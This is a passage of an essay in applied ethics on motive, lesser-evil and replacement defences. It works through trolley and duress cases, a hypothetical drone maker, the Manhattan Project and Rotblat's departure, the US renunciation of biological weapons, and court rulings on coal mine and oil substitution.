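
Suppose the passer-by at the trolley switch hates the workman on the side track. She diverts the trolley to kill him and doesn't care about the five people she saves. Enoch thinks she has done the right thing for the wrong reason. She may be as blameworthy as a murderer, but diverting the trolley is still permissible, because it saves the same five people whatever she feels about the workman.

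Enoch follows Judith Thomson, who argued that an agent's intentions don't affect whether an act is permissible. Walen reports that Thomson thought it absurd to give advice on any other basis. If the passer-by asked whether it was permissible to divert the trolley, nobody would tell her that it depended on whether she would act out of kindness or hatred. In a related example, a second passer-by has better motives but is clumsy with switches. It would be odd for him to stop her so that he could divert the trolley himself, since he might fail and the five would die.

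These examples are less decisive than they look. Someone who asks for advice usually wants to know about her options, so an adviser might leave out her motives even if they mattered. And the clumsy passer-by may have to put saving five lives ahead of preventing one person from acting wrongly. In *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, Markoč (2016) agrees that intentions are never in themselves a reason why an act is permissible or forbidden, but he finds the best-known arguments for this view flawed, including those from advice and intervention. He thinks the strongest evidence for the view is that attempts to show the opposite have failed.

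If the view is correct, and if humanitarian benefits made it permissible to invade Iraq, then it was permissible even for a government that was only trying to please President Bush, though that government could still deserve blame. Enoch thinks the requirement that the good outcome be the agent's reason is plausible only as a claim about blame, so he reads Cryer and Simester as making that claim. The same distinction applies to the woman who killed for an inheritance. She was clearly at fault, but it doesn't follow that someone who knew about the explosives should have saved her victim.

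### Good outcomes as conditions of action

Enoch then argues that a good outcome can reduce blame even when the agent wasn't aiming at it. Cryer and Simester sort what we knowingly bring about into ends, means and side effects, and assume that side effects play no part in moving us to act. Frances Kamm's work shows that this list omits effects that are neither ends nor means but are still conditions of our acting. In her example, you give a party to entertain your friends, knowing that they will feel obliged to help you clean up. Making them feel obliged is neither your goal nor a way of entertaining anybody, but you wouldn't give the party if you had to do all the cleaning yourself.

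A car's low price can play the same role. Suppose a father buys a car to drive to work and take his daughter to kindergarten, but wouldn't have bought it if it had cost much more. The low price doesn't get him to work, but he can sensibly mention it if a friend asks whether buying the car was a good idea.

In Enoch's moral example, Dave hates Bob and wants to kill him, but would never commit murder because he knows it is wrong. Dave then sees that Bob is about to carry out a serious and unjustified assault on Andy. Dave doesn't care about Andy, but he takes the opportunity to kill Bob, which protects Andy. Enoch asks us to assume that killing Bob in these circumstances is permissible.

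Dave would not have killed Bob if this hadn't protected Andy, and he would not have protected Andy if he hadn't hated Bob, so he differs from someone with two motives that would each have been enough. Enoch thinks Dave is less blameworthy than someone who would have killed Bob whether or not it was permissible, and perhaps not blameworthy at all for what he did. Because Dave was waiting for a situation in which killing Bob would be permissible, it isn't just luck that the killing protected Andy, and he isn't a hypocrite if he mentions Andy in his defence.

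Blair may have meant something similar. On Enoch's reading of the speech, Britain would not have invaded for humanitarian reasons alone, but it also would not have used force to uphold the resolutions unless it expected Iraqis to benefit. The expected benefit would then have been a condition of its action, so Blair could mention it without hypocrisy. Enoch doesn't claim to know whether this was true.

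Cryer and Simester anticipate this point in a footnote. They accept that the humanitarian benefits may have influenced the decision in this way, but say that this is not the right kind of influence to justify invading. Enoch objects that they don't explain what the right kind would be. He adds that their complaint about hypocrisy applies only to considerations that had no influence at all. And if it is hypocritical to use such a consideration to defend an invasion, he can't see why it would be less hypocritical to use it to defend the civilian deaths.

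Whether Enoch's excuse applies depends on *why* the good outcome is a condition for acting. Suppose Dave has a cousin who also hates Bob but has no moral objection to murder. The cousin waits until Bob is attacking someone because he wants a defence in court. Like Dave, he wouldn't act unless it protected Andy, but only because he is afraid of prison. Enoch excuses Dave because morality limits what Dave will do, but it doesn't limit what the cousin will do. A company is in the cousin's position if it would drop a dangerous project if there were no worse rival, but only because it would then have no justification to give journalists.

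Enoch ends by questioning whether any of this applies to states. A government's intentions are a rather artificial product of its officials' beliefs, its procedures and its political compromises. Even if a person's good will has some special value, it is hard to believe that a state's does. People may be allowed to concentrate on their own actions and leave some consequences to chance, but governments have to take responsibility for everything they expect to happen. If so, even the side effects of a state's actions might help to justify them. Companies also make decisions through compromise, and a company's founders, investors and engineers may all have different motives, so there may be no single reason why it built something.

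### Robbers under duress and a poisoned pipe

Victor Tadros holds that motives can affect what is permissible. In *The Ends of Harm* (2011), he defends the means principle, which forbids, with limited exceptions, using a person as a means to some good. In his view, whether someone uses another person depends on what she intends. He describes a permissible act as one open to a properly motivated person. The passer-by who diverts the trolley out of hatred therefore acts wrongly, even though someone who wanted to save the five could permissibly have done the same.

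Walen disagrees with Tadros but sets out the cases that support Tadros's view. In one, the members of a gang have all pledged to kill the relatives of anyone who backs out of a crime. The gang decides to rob a post office. Nearly everyone is keen, but one member wants to give up crime and takes part only to protect her family. She can plead duress, but the others can't, even though they face the same threat. The threat therefore excuses or justifies taking part in the robbery only if it is the person's reason for doing so.

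This case is uncomfortably similar to a race between companies. Each company can say that the others would punish it for dropping out, even if all of them would have joined without that pressure.

In the other case, two people independently put poison into the pipe that supplies a man's house. Either dose alone would kill him slowly and painfully, but together they kill him quickly. If the second poisoner can't save him and only wants to spare him pain, it seems at least plausible that she acts permissibly, but if she wants him dead, she acts wrongly. She adds the same poison with the same effect either way, so the difference seems to come from her motive.

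Walen replies that Tadros's view makes motive matter too much. He thinks that someone who topples a man into the trolley's path to save the five commits murder. But that person at least has a good aim, while the hateful passer-by has a bad one, so a theory that judges acts by their intentions seems to imply that the passer-by is at least as bad. Walen finds this implausible. He compares her to someone who exploits a loophole. Her behaviour is odious, but other people could justifiably have caused the same death.

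Tadros thinks she is liable to punishment, but that there is a good reason not to punish her. If the law punished people like her, others with the same motives might leave the five to die. Walen agrees that nobody should punish her for murder but thinks Tadros's explanation is wrong, since it allows that she might deserve punishment.

To explain the gang and the poisoners, Walen distinguishes an illicit reason from an illicit intention. An illicit reason is a morally bad reason for acting, while an illicit intention is a plan that would lead the agent to act impermissibly if circumstances were different. The keen robbers have illicit intentions because they would rob the post office even if nobody were threatening them. The malicious poisoner has one too, because she would have added her poison even if it had done the victim no good. The hateful passer-by has an illicit reason, but if she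 would divert the trolley only when doing so was permissible, she has no illicit intention. Walen thinks it is often permissible to act on an illicit reason, but wrong to act on an illicit intention.

Tadros objects that too many people would be guilty under this test. Suppose a man orders coffee, intending to shoot the barista if she refuses to serve him. She serves him, and he pays and leaves. He had an illicit intention, but he hasn't committed a crime like the poisoner's. Walen answers that the customer's main reason was harmless and he didn't expect to shoot anyone, whereas the poisoner set out to kill. But Walen can't hold the poisoner guilty of murder, because he accepts that adding the poison was justifiable. He would hold her guilty of the equivalent of attempted murder if she didn't know that the poison would spare the victim pain, and of attempted manslaughter if she did. Tadros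 thinks this misses what she did wrong, which was to kill someone. Walen admits that his conclusion is counterintuitive.

### A company that builds for profit

To apply these views to the drone company, suppose its drone will kill 100 bystanders and the rival's would kill 1,000 people in the same population. The rival will enter the market only if the company stays out, and there is no less harmful way to stop it. The director knows all this, but she is building the drone to make money.

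Two kinds of director could fit this description. If there had been no rival, an indifferent director would still have built the drone, while a constrained director would have dropped the project because the drone would simply have killed 100 people.

| View | Indifferent director | Constrained director |
|---|---|---|
| The simple view: the facts are enough | Justified | Justified |
| Gardner's original view: she must act for a good enough reason | Not justified, if the bystanders' rights rule out profit as a reason | Unclear, since saving lives is a condition of her action but not her aim |
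| Simester's view: her own reason must be weighty enough | Not justified, since profit doesn't outweigh 100 deaths | Unclear in the same way |
| Excuse plus: she would also need an excuse if the rival weren't real | Not justified | Probably justified, if she has good evidence about the rival |
| Side effects can't justify an intended wrong | Depends on whether building the drone is itself a wrong | The same |
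| Motive affects blame but not permissibility | Permissible, but she is blameworthy | Permissible, and she deserves less blame or none |
| Tadros's view of duress | Probably impermissible, since she is like the keen robbers | Unclear |
| The rule against illicit intentions | Wrong to act on her plan | Permissible |

The drone maker is easier to defend than Britain under Cryer and Simester's argument. She doesn't intend to kill any bystanders, so she may count the lives she saves from the rival's drone when she defends the deaths caused by hers, even though saving them wasn't her aim. But if making the drone were itself a wrong, perhaps because it broke a treaty, she would be doing something forbidden on purpose, and could justify it only if she were doing it to keep the rival out.

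The other views differ most on the indifferent director. On Enoch's view, a regulator who agreed with all the facts would have no reason to stop her just because she was greedy. If her company closed, the rival would take its place and 900 more people would die. Even someone who thinks she is acting wrongly might let her continue to prevent those deaths, much as Tadros would leave the hateful passer-by unpunished.

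But her motives are good evidence of what she will do next. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the rival will go bankrupt before either company has sold a drone. If that happens, the constrained director will stop, and the indifferent one will go on to kill 100 people for nothing. Compared with closing the company now,

expected lives saved by the constrained director = 0.05 × 900 = 45;

expected lives saved by the indifferent director = 0.05 × 900 − 0.95 × 100 = −50.

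So it could be right to let one director continue and to stop the other, since a bad character can be a sign that someone will harm people later. This is compatible with Markoč's view, because he denies only that intentions matter in themselves.

The two directors are easiest to tell apart when the rival drops out. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, for example, left the atomic bomb project when he learned that Germany had abandoned its own bomb. Companies whose safety commitments depend on what their competitors do will face the same test if those competitors slow down. If a company mentions its rival only after critics attack the project, the rival probably wasn't why the company started. Its lesser-evil defence may still be correct, but regulators would have more reason to check whether it plans to stop if the rival does.

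## The atomic bomb and biological weapons: building or renouncing because of a rival

Rotblat was one of many scientists who worked on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Their defence was also a lesser-evil one, but unlike the drone company, which could keep its rival out of the market, they had no way to stop Germany from building a bomb. They hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using his.

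### The case for starting

In the summer of 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, worked with Albert Einstein on a letter to President Roosevelt. Einstein wrote that a single bomb of a new type, carried by boat into a port, might destroy the whole port and some of the land around it (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The two men also told Roosevelt that the United States lacked good uranium ore, suggested that he appoint someone to liaise with the physicists, and indirectly asked for funding (Library of Congress, 2020). The letter didn't reach him until October.

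Einstein mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph of his letter to Roosevelt (1939). He reported that the Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines they had taken over. He suggested this might be because the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments on uranium. This was thin evidence of a bomb project, and Einstein didn't explain how an American bomb would protect anyone from a German one.

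Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, gave the British government that explanation in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* of March 1940. Their argument had five steps.

1. Scientists had already published all the relevant theory, so Germany might well be developing the bomb.
2. No shelter could protect people from it on a large scale.
3. The most effective reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar bomb.
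4. Separating enough uranium would take several months at best, so it would be too late to start once Germany had a bomb.
5. Britain should therefore begin as soon as possible, even if it didn't intend to attack anyone.

Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the bomb, and they wanted their report kept secret in case a rumour gave a German scientist the idea. But their argument didn't depend on such information, because Britain would lose the chance to respond if it waited for proof. They also expected radioactivity spread by the wind to kill many civilians, which they thought might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use.

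Frisch and Peierls estimated that a bomb would need about a pound of separated uranium, and warned that this was their one uncertain figure. The first American uranium bomb needed roughly 70 kilograms, about 150 times as much, so their estimate made the danger look closer than it was.

In Liverpool, Rotblat also concluded that the Allies needed the bomb so that they could threaten to retaliate if Hitler used one. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls that he thought of the bomb in February 1939 but tried to forget it, because he believed scientists shouldn't work on weapons of mass destruction. He changed his mind when Germany overran Poland, his own country, and began experiments later that year.

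Rotblat later called this reasoning folly. In a passage quoted by Miller (2005), he writes that deterrence would not have worked on Hitler, whose last order from his Berlin bunker would very likely have been to destroy London, whatever happened to Germany afterwards. If he was right, the third step of the argument fails, because an Allied bomb would not have prevented the greater evil even if Germany had built one too.

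### How close Germany came

Germany began a uranium project in September 1939. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) estimates what Germany could have achieved, using the costs, staffing and timetable of the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the bomb. It concludes that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944, but only if Germany had started an aggressive programme by about mid-1940, and even then the chance of success was small.

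Frisch and Peierls wrote in March 1940, when, by this estimate, the danger they feared was still possible but unlikely. It then receded. The German army's weapons office withdrew from the nuclear project in 1942, and a research council continued it unchanged. By June of that year Albert Speer, the munitions minister, was convinced that an atomic bomb was not worth pursuing. Germany spent a total of 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, by one estimate, while the Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars.

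Historians still disagree about what the German scientists were doing. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks the answer depends on what it means to "try" to build a bomb. The Nazi state never made the necessary industrial effort, but in his view the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply, arguing that the Germans never matched Frisch and Peierls's understanding of how a bomb would work and never started a bomb programme that could fail. A year earlier, Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, had called the programme a spectacular failure and listed poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes.

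The dispute matters a great deal for judging the German scientists but less for judging the Allied ones, because both sides agree that Germany was never close to having a bomb. If what people ought to do depends on all the facts, the Allied scientists may have had only an excuse for starting, not a justification, since the rival they feared was not building a bomb. If it depends on the evidence available to them, they had a good case in 1940, because German physicists were among the best in the world and nobody yet knew how large a factory a bomb would require.

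In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it difficult to imagine the United States investing so much in such a futuristic weapon without the German project and credible reports about it. If he is right, the mistaken expectation of a race helped drive the American investment, although Germany made no comparable effort.

### What the Allies knew, and when

American fears of a German bomb were greatest in mid-1942. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He seems to have been sincere, but he had no access to intelligence about Germany, and his warning was also an argument for speeding up his own project.

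By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany was not making progress toward a bomb. It could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, all too easily, and it saw no sign of the factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this conclusion as final while there were still reports that Germany had enough raw material. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, told members of Congress in February that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, but in June he spoke of the race to some of them in the past tense.

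Better evidence came from Alsos, an American unit that followed the advancing troops to seize laboratories, documents and scientists. HistoryNet reports that the team reached Strasbourg in November 1944, as soon as Allied soldiers entered the city, because the Germans had put several leading scientists in the university there. The scientists refused to talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who was the team's scientific leader, found a large collection of their papers. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one within a reasonable time. Groves seems to have had doubts until the Allies captured the remaining people and materials in the spring of 1945.

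Groves had some reason to be cautious, because overlooking a German bomb would have been disastrous. But he wanted proof that no German project existed, which nobody could provide before Germany's defeat. A developer who demands the same kind of proof can keep citing a rival long after the evidence suggests there isn't one.

### Rotblat's departure

*Leaving the bomb project* (1985) was Rotblat's first public explanation of why he had left. He had arrived early in 1944 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In the part of the article reprinted as *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner that March at the home of James Chadwick, the head of the British team, where Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this was a betrayal of an ally, since thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany.

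Rotblat nevertheless stayed until the end of the year. When it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, he writes, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he asked to go home. The laboratory's intelligence chief then produced a thick file and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the conversations reported in the file were fabricated. The chief conceded that the file was worthless, but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

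Because Rotblat was ordered to keep quiet, his departure did much less good than it might have. Glover valued refusals partly because they influence other scientists, and Rotblat's colleagues couldn't follow an example they didn't know about. The project also finished the bomb without him. If he should take part only while the work served its original purpose, he had a reason to leave, but he could hardly expect leaving to change the result.

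His account may also be too simple. In the later interview, he says he realised as soon as he reached Los Alamos that his fear was groundless. The Americans were making an enormous effort with their resources practically intact and were still far from a bomb, so Germany was very unlikely to have one before it lost the war. He stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. This explains why he didn't leave sooner, but it also means he worked on the bomb for most of a year to guard against a danger he thought remote.

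Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, explains his departure differently. In Brown's account, Groves was worried about French scientists on the project who wanted to visit their former chief, a known Communist, in newly liberated Paris. Chadwick found it convenient to calm the dispute by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team, and Rotblat was pushed out because he had kept his Polish citizenship. The abstract of *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also reports that Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with some aspects of his account. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances far more complicated than the 1985 article suggests, "but no less noble".

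Rotblat may have wanted to leave at the same time as Chadwick wanted him to go. The uncertainty about why he left matters more for judging how much credit he deserves than for judging whether the German threat still justified the work.

### Whether the justification lapsed

The original justification depended on how likely a German bomb was and whether a counter-threat would deter Hitler from using it. Let *p* be the chance that Germany gets a bomb, *d* the chance that an Allied bomb would then deter Hitler, and *L* the number of people a German attack would kill. Then

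expected lives saved by having an Allied bomb = *p* × *d* × *L*.

Suppose *L* is 500,000 and a finished Allied bomb would itself lead to 20,000 expected deaths, through its use or a later arms race. These figures and the probabilities below are invented.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths from the Allied bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940, if Hitler can probably be deterred | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
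| 1940, if Rotblat's later view of Hitler is right | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Late 1944, with the first estimate of deterrence | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 20,000 |

In the first row, the case for starting is much better if the Allies will reliably stop when the German threat disappears. The chance that they finish the bomb is then only 0.2, so the expected deaths from it fall from 20,000 to 4,000. But the scientists couldn't guarantee that the project would stop, because Groves and his superiors made that decision.

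On these numbers, the original justification had lapsed by the end of 1944. It might still have been right to continue for another reason, and the war with Japan supplied one. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (16 June 1945), the scientists advising the government on the use of the bomb recognised an obligation to use it to help save American lives. This was also a lesser-evil argument, but it didn't depend on a rival's bomb. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a threat that might never have to be carried out, whereas this argument required the United States to use the bomb on a country that had no such weapon. Historians still dispute whether Japan would have surrendered soon anyway.

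Five days earlier, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, had argued against a surprise attack. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) anticipated the complaint that it was strange for scientists to start work on a weapon and then hesitate to use it. The scientists replied that they had worked so fast because they feared that Germany could build a bomb and would have no moral constraints about using it, but that reason had never applied to Japan.

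The Franck Report of June 1945 proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. It warned that a surprise attack might destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. If no agreement was possible, the report saw even more reason to delay revealing the bomb, because an arms race would begin in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration. It expected other countries to take three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first bomb four years later.

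Franck and his colleagues believed that others would build the bomb, but concluded that the United States should hold back rather than hurry. Their argument did not persuade Stimson and his advisers, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011).

### What staying shows about motive

Rotblat asked why colleagues who had joined mainly because of Germany didn't leave when he did. The most common answer was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. These scientists meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the first test. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to work against its use once there was peace. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples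 and were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

The scientists' decision to stay is better evidence of what their motives had become than of why they joined, so it doesn't show that Germany had been a pretext. Someone may join a project to stop Hitler and stay because the physics is fascinating. For such a person, the German threat could have been the aim in 1942, or at least a condition of taking part, and no longer have mattered by 1945. Those who feared for their careers weren't necessarily insincere either, since they stayed against their own judgement.

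Many of them also may not have known what Rotblat knew. Franck and colleagues wrote that they had worried constantly about German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, the historian Stan Norris says that Groves tried to limit the spread of the Alsos findings so that the scientists would keep working. But nobody could still believe in a German bomb after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and anyone who kept working toward the first test in July needed another reason.

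People could stay on the project and still object to its purpose, as Szilard did. He had helped to start the American effort in 1939, and in 1945 he argued from the Chicago laboratory against using the bomb without warning. He failed, but he probably had a better chance of influencing the decision from there than Rotblat had from Liverpool.

### The United States gives up biological weapons

The American biological weapons programme also began during the Second World War, partly out of fear that Germany and Japan were developing such weapons. Japan was developing them and used them in China, but Germany had made little progress. By the 1960s, the United States had stockpiled several pathogens and tested ways of spreading them over large areas.

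On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States would never use them, even in retaliation. It would destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. He extended the policy to toxins a few months later. He supported a British proposal for a treaty but didn't wait for the Soviet Union to make a similar promise.

Nixon's main reason for renouncing biological weapons was that the United States didn't need them. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and his speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying privately that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear bombs. Military planners also considered biological weapons unreliable, since they act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side. The Joint Chiefs of Staff nonetheless wanted to keep some capability. Nixon also faced political pressure after a nerve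 gas accident killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968 and critics attacked the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others reversed the usual argument about rivals. They argued that by developing biological weapons, the United States would show other countries that the weapons worked and how to make them. Biological weapons could be much cheaper than nuclear ones, so they might give poor countries a way to threaten rich ones. A country with a large nuclear arsenal had little to gain from the spread of such weapons.

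### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later emigrated to the United States, said the programme had prepared to produce smallpox by the tonne.

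In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, another Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had existed.

It is not clear why the Soviet leaders did this. Some former participants said they had never believed that the Americans had stopped. Soviet biologists also had reason to want military money, because it helped them catch up with Western genetics. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the United States made matters worse by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret American work. If Soviet leaders believed those reports, they were responding to apparent American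 cheating, so the case is a poor test of how a country responds when it believes its rival has shown restraint.

### Whether American restraint was pointless

The Soviet programme shows that a rival won't always stop if you do, but restraint can be worthwhile even if the rival carries on. George's rival would have taken the job that George refused, whereas the Soviet Union already had a programme, so if the United States had also continued, there would have been two programmes instead of one.

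Suppose the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes each had an independent 2 per cent chance per year of causing a fatal pathogen escape. The yearly risk of at least one such escape would be 1 − 0.98² = 3.96 per cent with both programmes running and 2 per cent with only one. The United States would therefore roughly halve the risk by stopping, even if its decision had no effect on the Soviet programme. It would also save money and leave fewer experts and samples through which the weapons could spread to other countries.

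A critic who calls the restraint pointless would have to show that American biological weapons would have prevented some greater harm. That is doubtful, because American nuclear weapons already gave the Soviet Union a strong reason not to attack. Most of Nixon's reasons would still have been good even if he had known that the Soviets would cheat.

The renunciation may still have had drawbacks. The United States gave up a programme it might have traded for inspections. Its analysts may also have found the Soviet programme harder to recognise once their own country no longer had one. If the Soviet Union had used its biological weapons in a war, Americans might have wished for better defences, though Nixon's policy allowed research on vaccines and detection. No such attack happened, perhaps because of nuclear deterrence, Soviet caution or luck.

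The effect on Soviet decisions is even harder to estimate. If the American programme had continued, Moscow might have expanded its own faster, or accepted a treaty with inspections in return for an American halt.

A country without nuclear weapons couldn't have relied on Nixon's main argument. He could renounce anthrax whatever the Soviet Union did because the United States had nuclear weapons, the kind Rotblat had helped to build. Britain in 1940 had nothing comparable to answer a German atomic bomb with.

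## Coal mines and oil sales: courts and economists on whether others would replace the supply

The claim that someone else would step in is easier to check for coal and oil than it was for the atomic bomb in 1940, when nobody could measure how likely Germany was to build one. Rival coal and oil producers already exist, their products are similar, and buyers and sellers respond to public prices. Economists can therefore estimate how much of a missing supply others would replace, and judges have heard arguments on both sides.

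Producers argue that the world will burn the same amount of fuel whoever supplies it. If one company leaves its coal in the ground, they say, its customers will buy from another mine, so the company and its workers will lose money without any benefit to the climate. This is a no-difference defence. Some producers add a lesser-evil defence, arguing that the other mine would be dirtier.

### How much a withdrawal changes

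Suppose the world burns 100 million tonnes of a certain kind of coal a year, and one company stops supplying 1 million of them. The shortage raises the price, which leads other companies to mine more and some buyers to use less. The price stops rising when the extra mining and the reduced use add up to 1 million tonnes.

Let *s* be the percentage by which other producers increase their supply when the price rises by 1 per cent, and *d* the percentage by which buyers reduce their demand. For a small withdrawal,

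fall in total consumption per unit withdrawn = *d* / (*s* + *d*).

If *s* is 1 and *d* is 0.5, the price rises by about two-thirds of 1 per cent. Other mines sell about 667,000 tonnes more, which replaces two-thirds of the coal, and buyers use about 333,000 tonnes less.

| Situation | *s* | *d* | Fall in consumption | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
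| Buyers have few alternatives | 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 91% |
| Other mines are nearly at capacity | 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| Other mines can expand very easily | 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |

Replacement is complete only if buyers ignore the price altogether, or if other producers can supply any amount without charging more.

Published estimates for fossil fuels fall well short of that. Two climate scientists, Erickson and Green, cited research on the United States in evidence to the Hague Court of Appeal (2024). The research estimated that if the country stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels, global consumption would fall by 20 to 60 per cent of the reduction in American production. Other producers would replace the remaining 40 to 80 per cent. In the formula, the 20 per cent estimate implies that other supply is four times as responsive as demand, and the 60 per cent estimate implies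 that it is only two-thirds as responsive.

### The coal mine at Rocky Hill

In December 2012, Gloucester Resources applied to open a coal mine at Rocky Hill, in the Gloucester Valley of New South Wales. A state planning commission refused permission in 2017, and the company appealed to the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019). The appeal was on the merits, as the barrister Josie Walker (2019) explains in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*. In many leading climate cases, courts decide only whether an official reached a decision lawfully, but here the judge, Brian Preston, had to decide for himself whether the mine should go ahead.

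The company estimated that running the mine would emit about 1.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gases over its lifetime, and that customers would emit at least another 36 million by burning the coal. Companies classify emissions from customers' use of their products as scope 3.

Gloucester Resources accepted that the world had to cut emissions rapidly but denied that this was a reason to refuse its mine. Its economist, Brian Fisher, said that Rocky Hill would produce coking coal, which most steelmakers need and can't easily replace. He argued that if Australian mines didn't meet the demand, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. Emissions might even increase, because Australian mines have some of the highest environmental standards in the world and their coal is high quality, so steelmakers need less of it. Economists use the term "carbon leakage" for a shift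 of production to countries with weaker climate policies.

Preston rejected the leakage argument because the company hadn't shown that any leakage would occur. The two sides' experts on coal demand disagreed about much else, but they agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet current and likely future demand, even for coal with Rocky Hill's properties, so production would not have to move abroad.

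The company's own figures suggest another weakness in this argument. Less than 5 per cent of the emissions would have come from running the mine, so stricter standards there could make only a small difference. If a foreign mine emitted three times as much to mine the same coal, the total would rise from 37.8 million tonnes to 41.4 million. If foreign mines like this replaced two-thirds of Rocky Hill's output, total emissions would be 27.6 million tonnes, about 10 million less than with Rocky Hill. On these assumptions, refusing the mine would increase emissions only if others replaced more than 91 per cent of its coal. A large difference in coal quality could lower that threshold.

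Preston was also not convinced that new foreign mines would replace the coal at all. India had taxed coal and introduced air pollution controls, and developing countries might follow Australia's example by refusing new mines. The company had provided no evidence about how supply, demand and price differences would affect substitution.

An American appeals court had made a similar ruling in 2017. The US Bureau of Land Management had approved coal mining leases, assuming that other sources would replace all of the coal if it refused. The court found nothing in the bureau's records to support this. For example, the bureau hadn't compared the price of coal from the leased land with the price of other coal, though a difference would affect how much buyers switched. The court also called the assumption irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

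*Wrong place, wrong time* (AUSPUBLAW, 2019), a legal commentary on the case, says that Preston was able to dismiss the substitution defence because he reviewed the latest expert evidence. But that evidence is less one-sided than his conclusion. If other Australian mines would sell more coal because Rocky Hill never opened, those mines would be the replacement. The experts' agreement therefore undermines the leakage claim but supports the substitution claim. The company's point that steelmakers have few alternatives also supports the substitution claim, since *d* would then be small.

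Preston could reply that the existing mines would have dug up their coal eventually, so selling it sooner would not increase total emissions. The climate scientist Will Steffen, who gave evidence against the mine, argued that existing and approved projects already account for all the emissions the carbon budget allows. Whether refusing Rocky Hill would reduce the total then depends on how much coal those mines would otherwise have left in the ground, which the judgment doesn't estimate.

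Preston also argued that a mine's unacceptable effects don't become acceptable just because some hypothetical other mine might have the same effects. This objection doesn't depend on the coal market, and it comes close to rejecting the no-difference defence's assumption that harms don't count if they would have happened anyway. But he was comparing a definite mine with an uncertain one, so it isn't clear what he would have said if the company had proved that another mine would open.

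Preston found that the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community were reason enough to refuse it, and that its emissions were a further reason, so his views on substitution didn't decide the case by themselves. The judgment has still influenced other decisions. According to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*, the state's planning commission used similar climate reasoning when it rejected the large Bylong coal mine in September 2019.

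### Shell and the oil it resells

In a case brought by the environmental organisation Milieudefensie and other claimants, a Dutch district court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from customers, by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024.

The appeal court agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a particular company should cut them. It gave the example of a business that switches from coal to gas supplied by Shell. Shell's scope 3 emissions would rise, but global emissions might fall because gas does less damage to the climate than coal. Shell could then defend the sale as the lesser evil.

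The court added that an order to cut scope 3 emissions might not achieve anything. About a third of Shell's reported scope 3 emissions come from oil and gas it produces itself, and the rest come from fuel it buys from other producers and resells. Since the order let Shell choose how to comply, Shell could make the whole 45 per cent cut by reselling less. The other producers would still extract the fuel, and another trader would sell it to the same customers.

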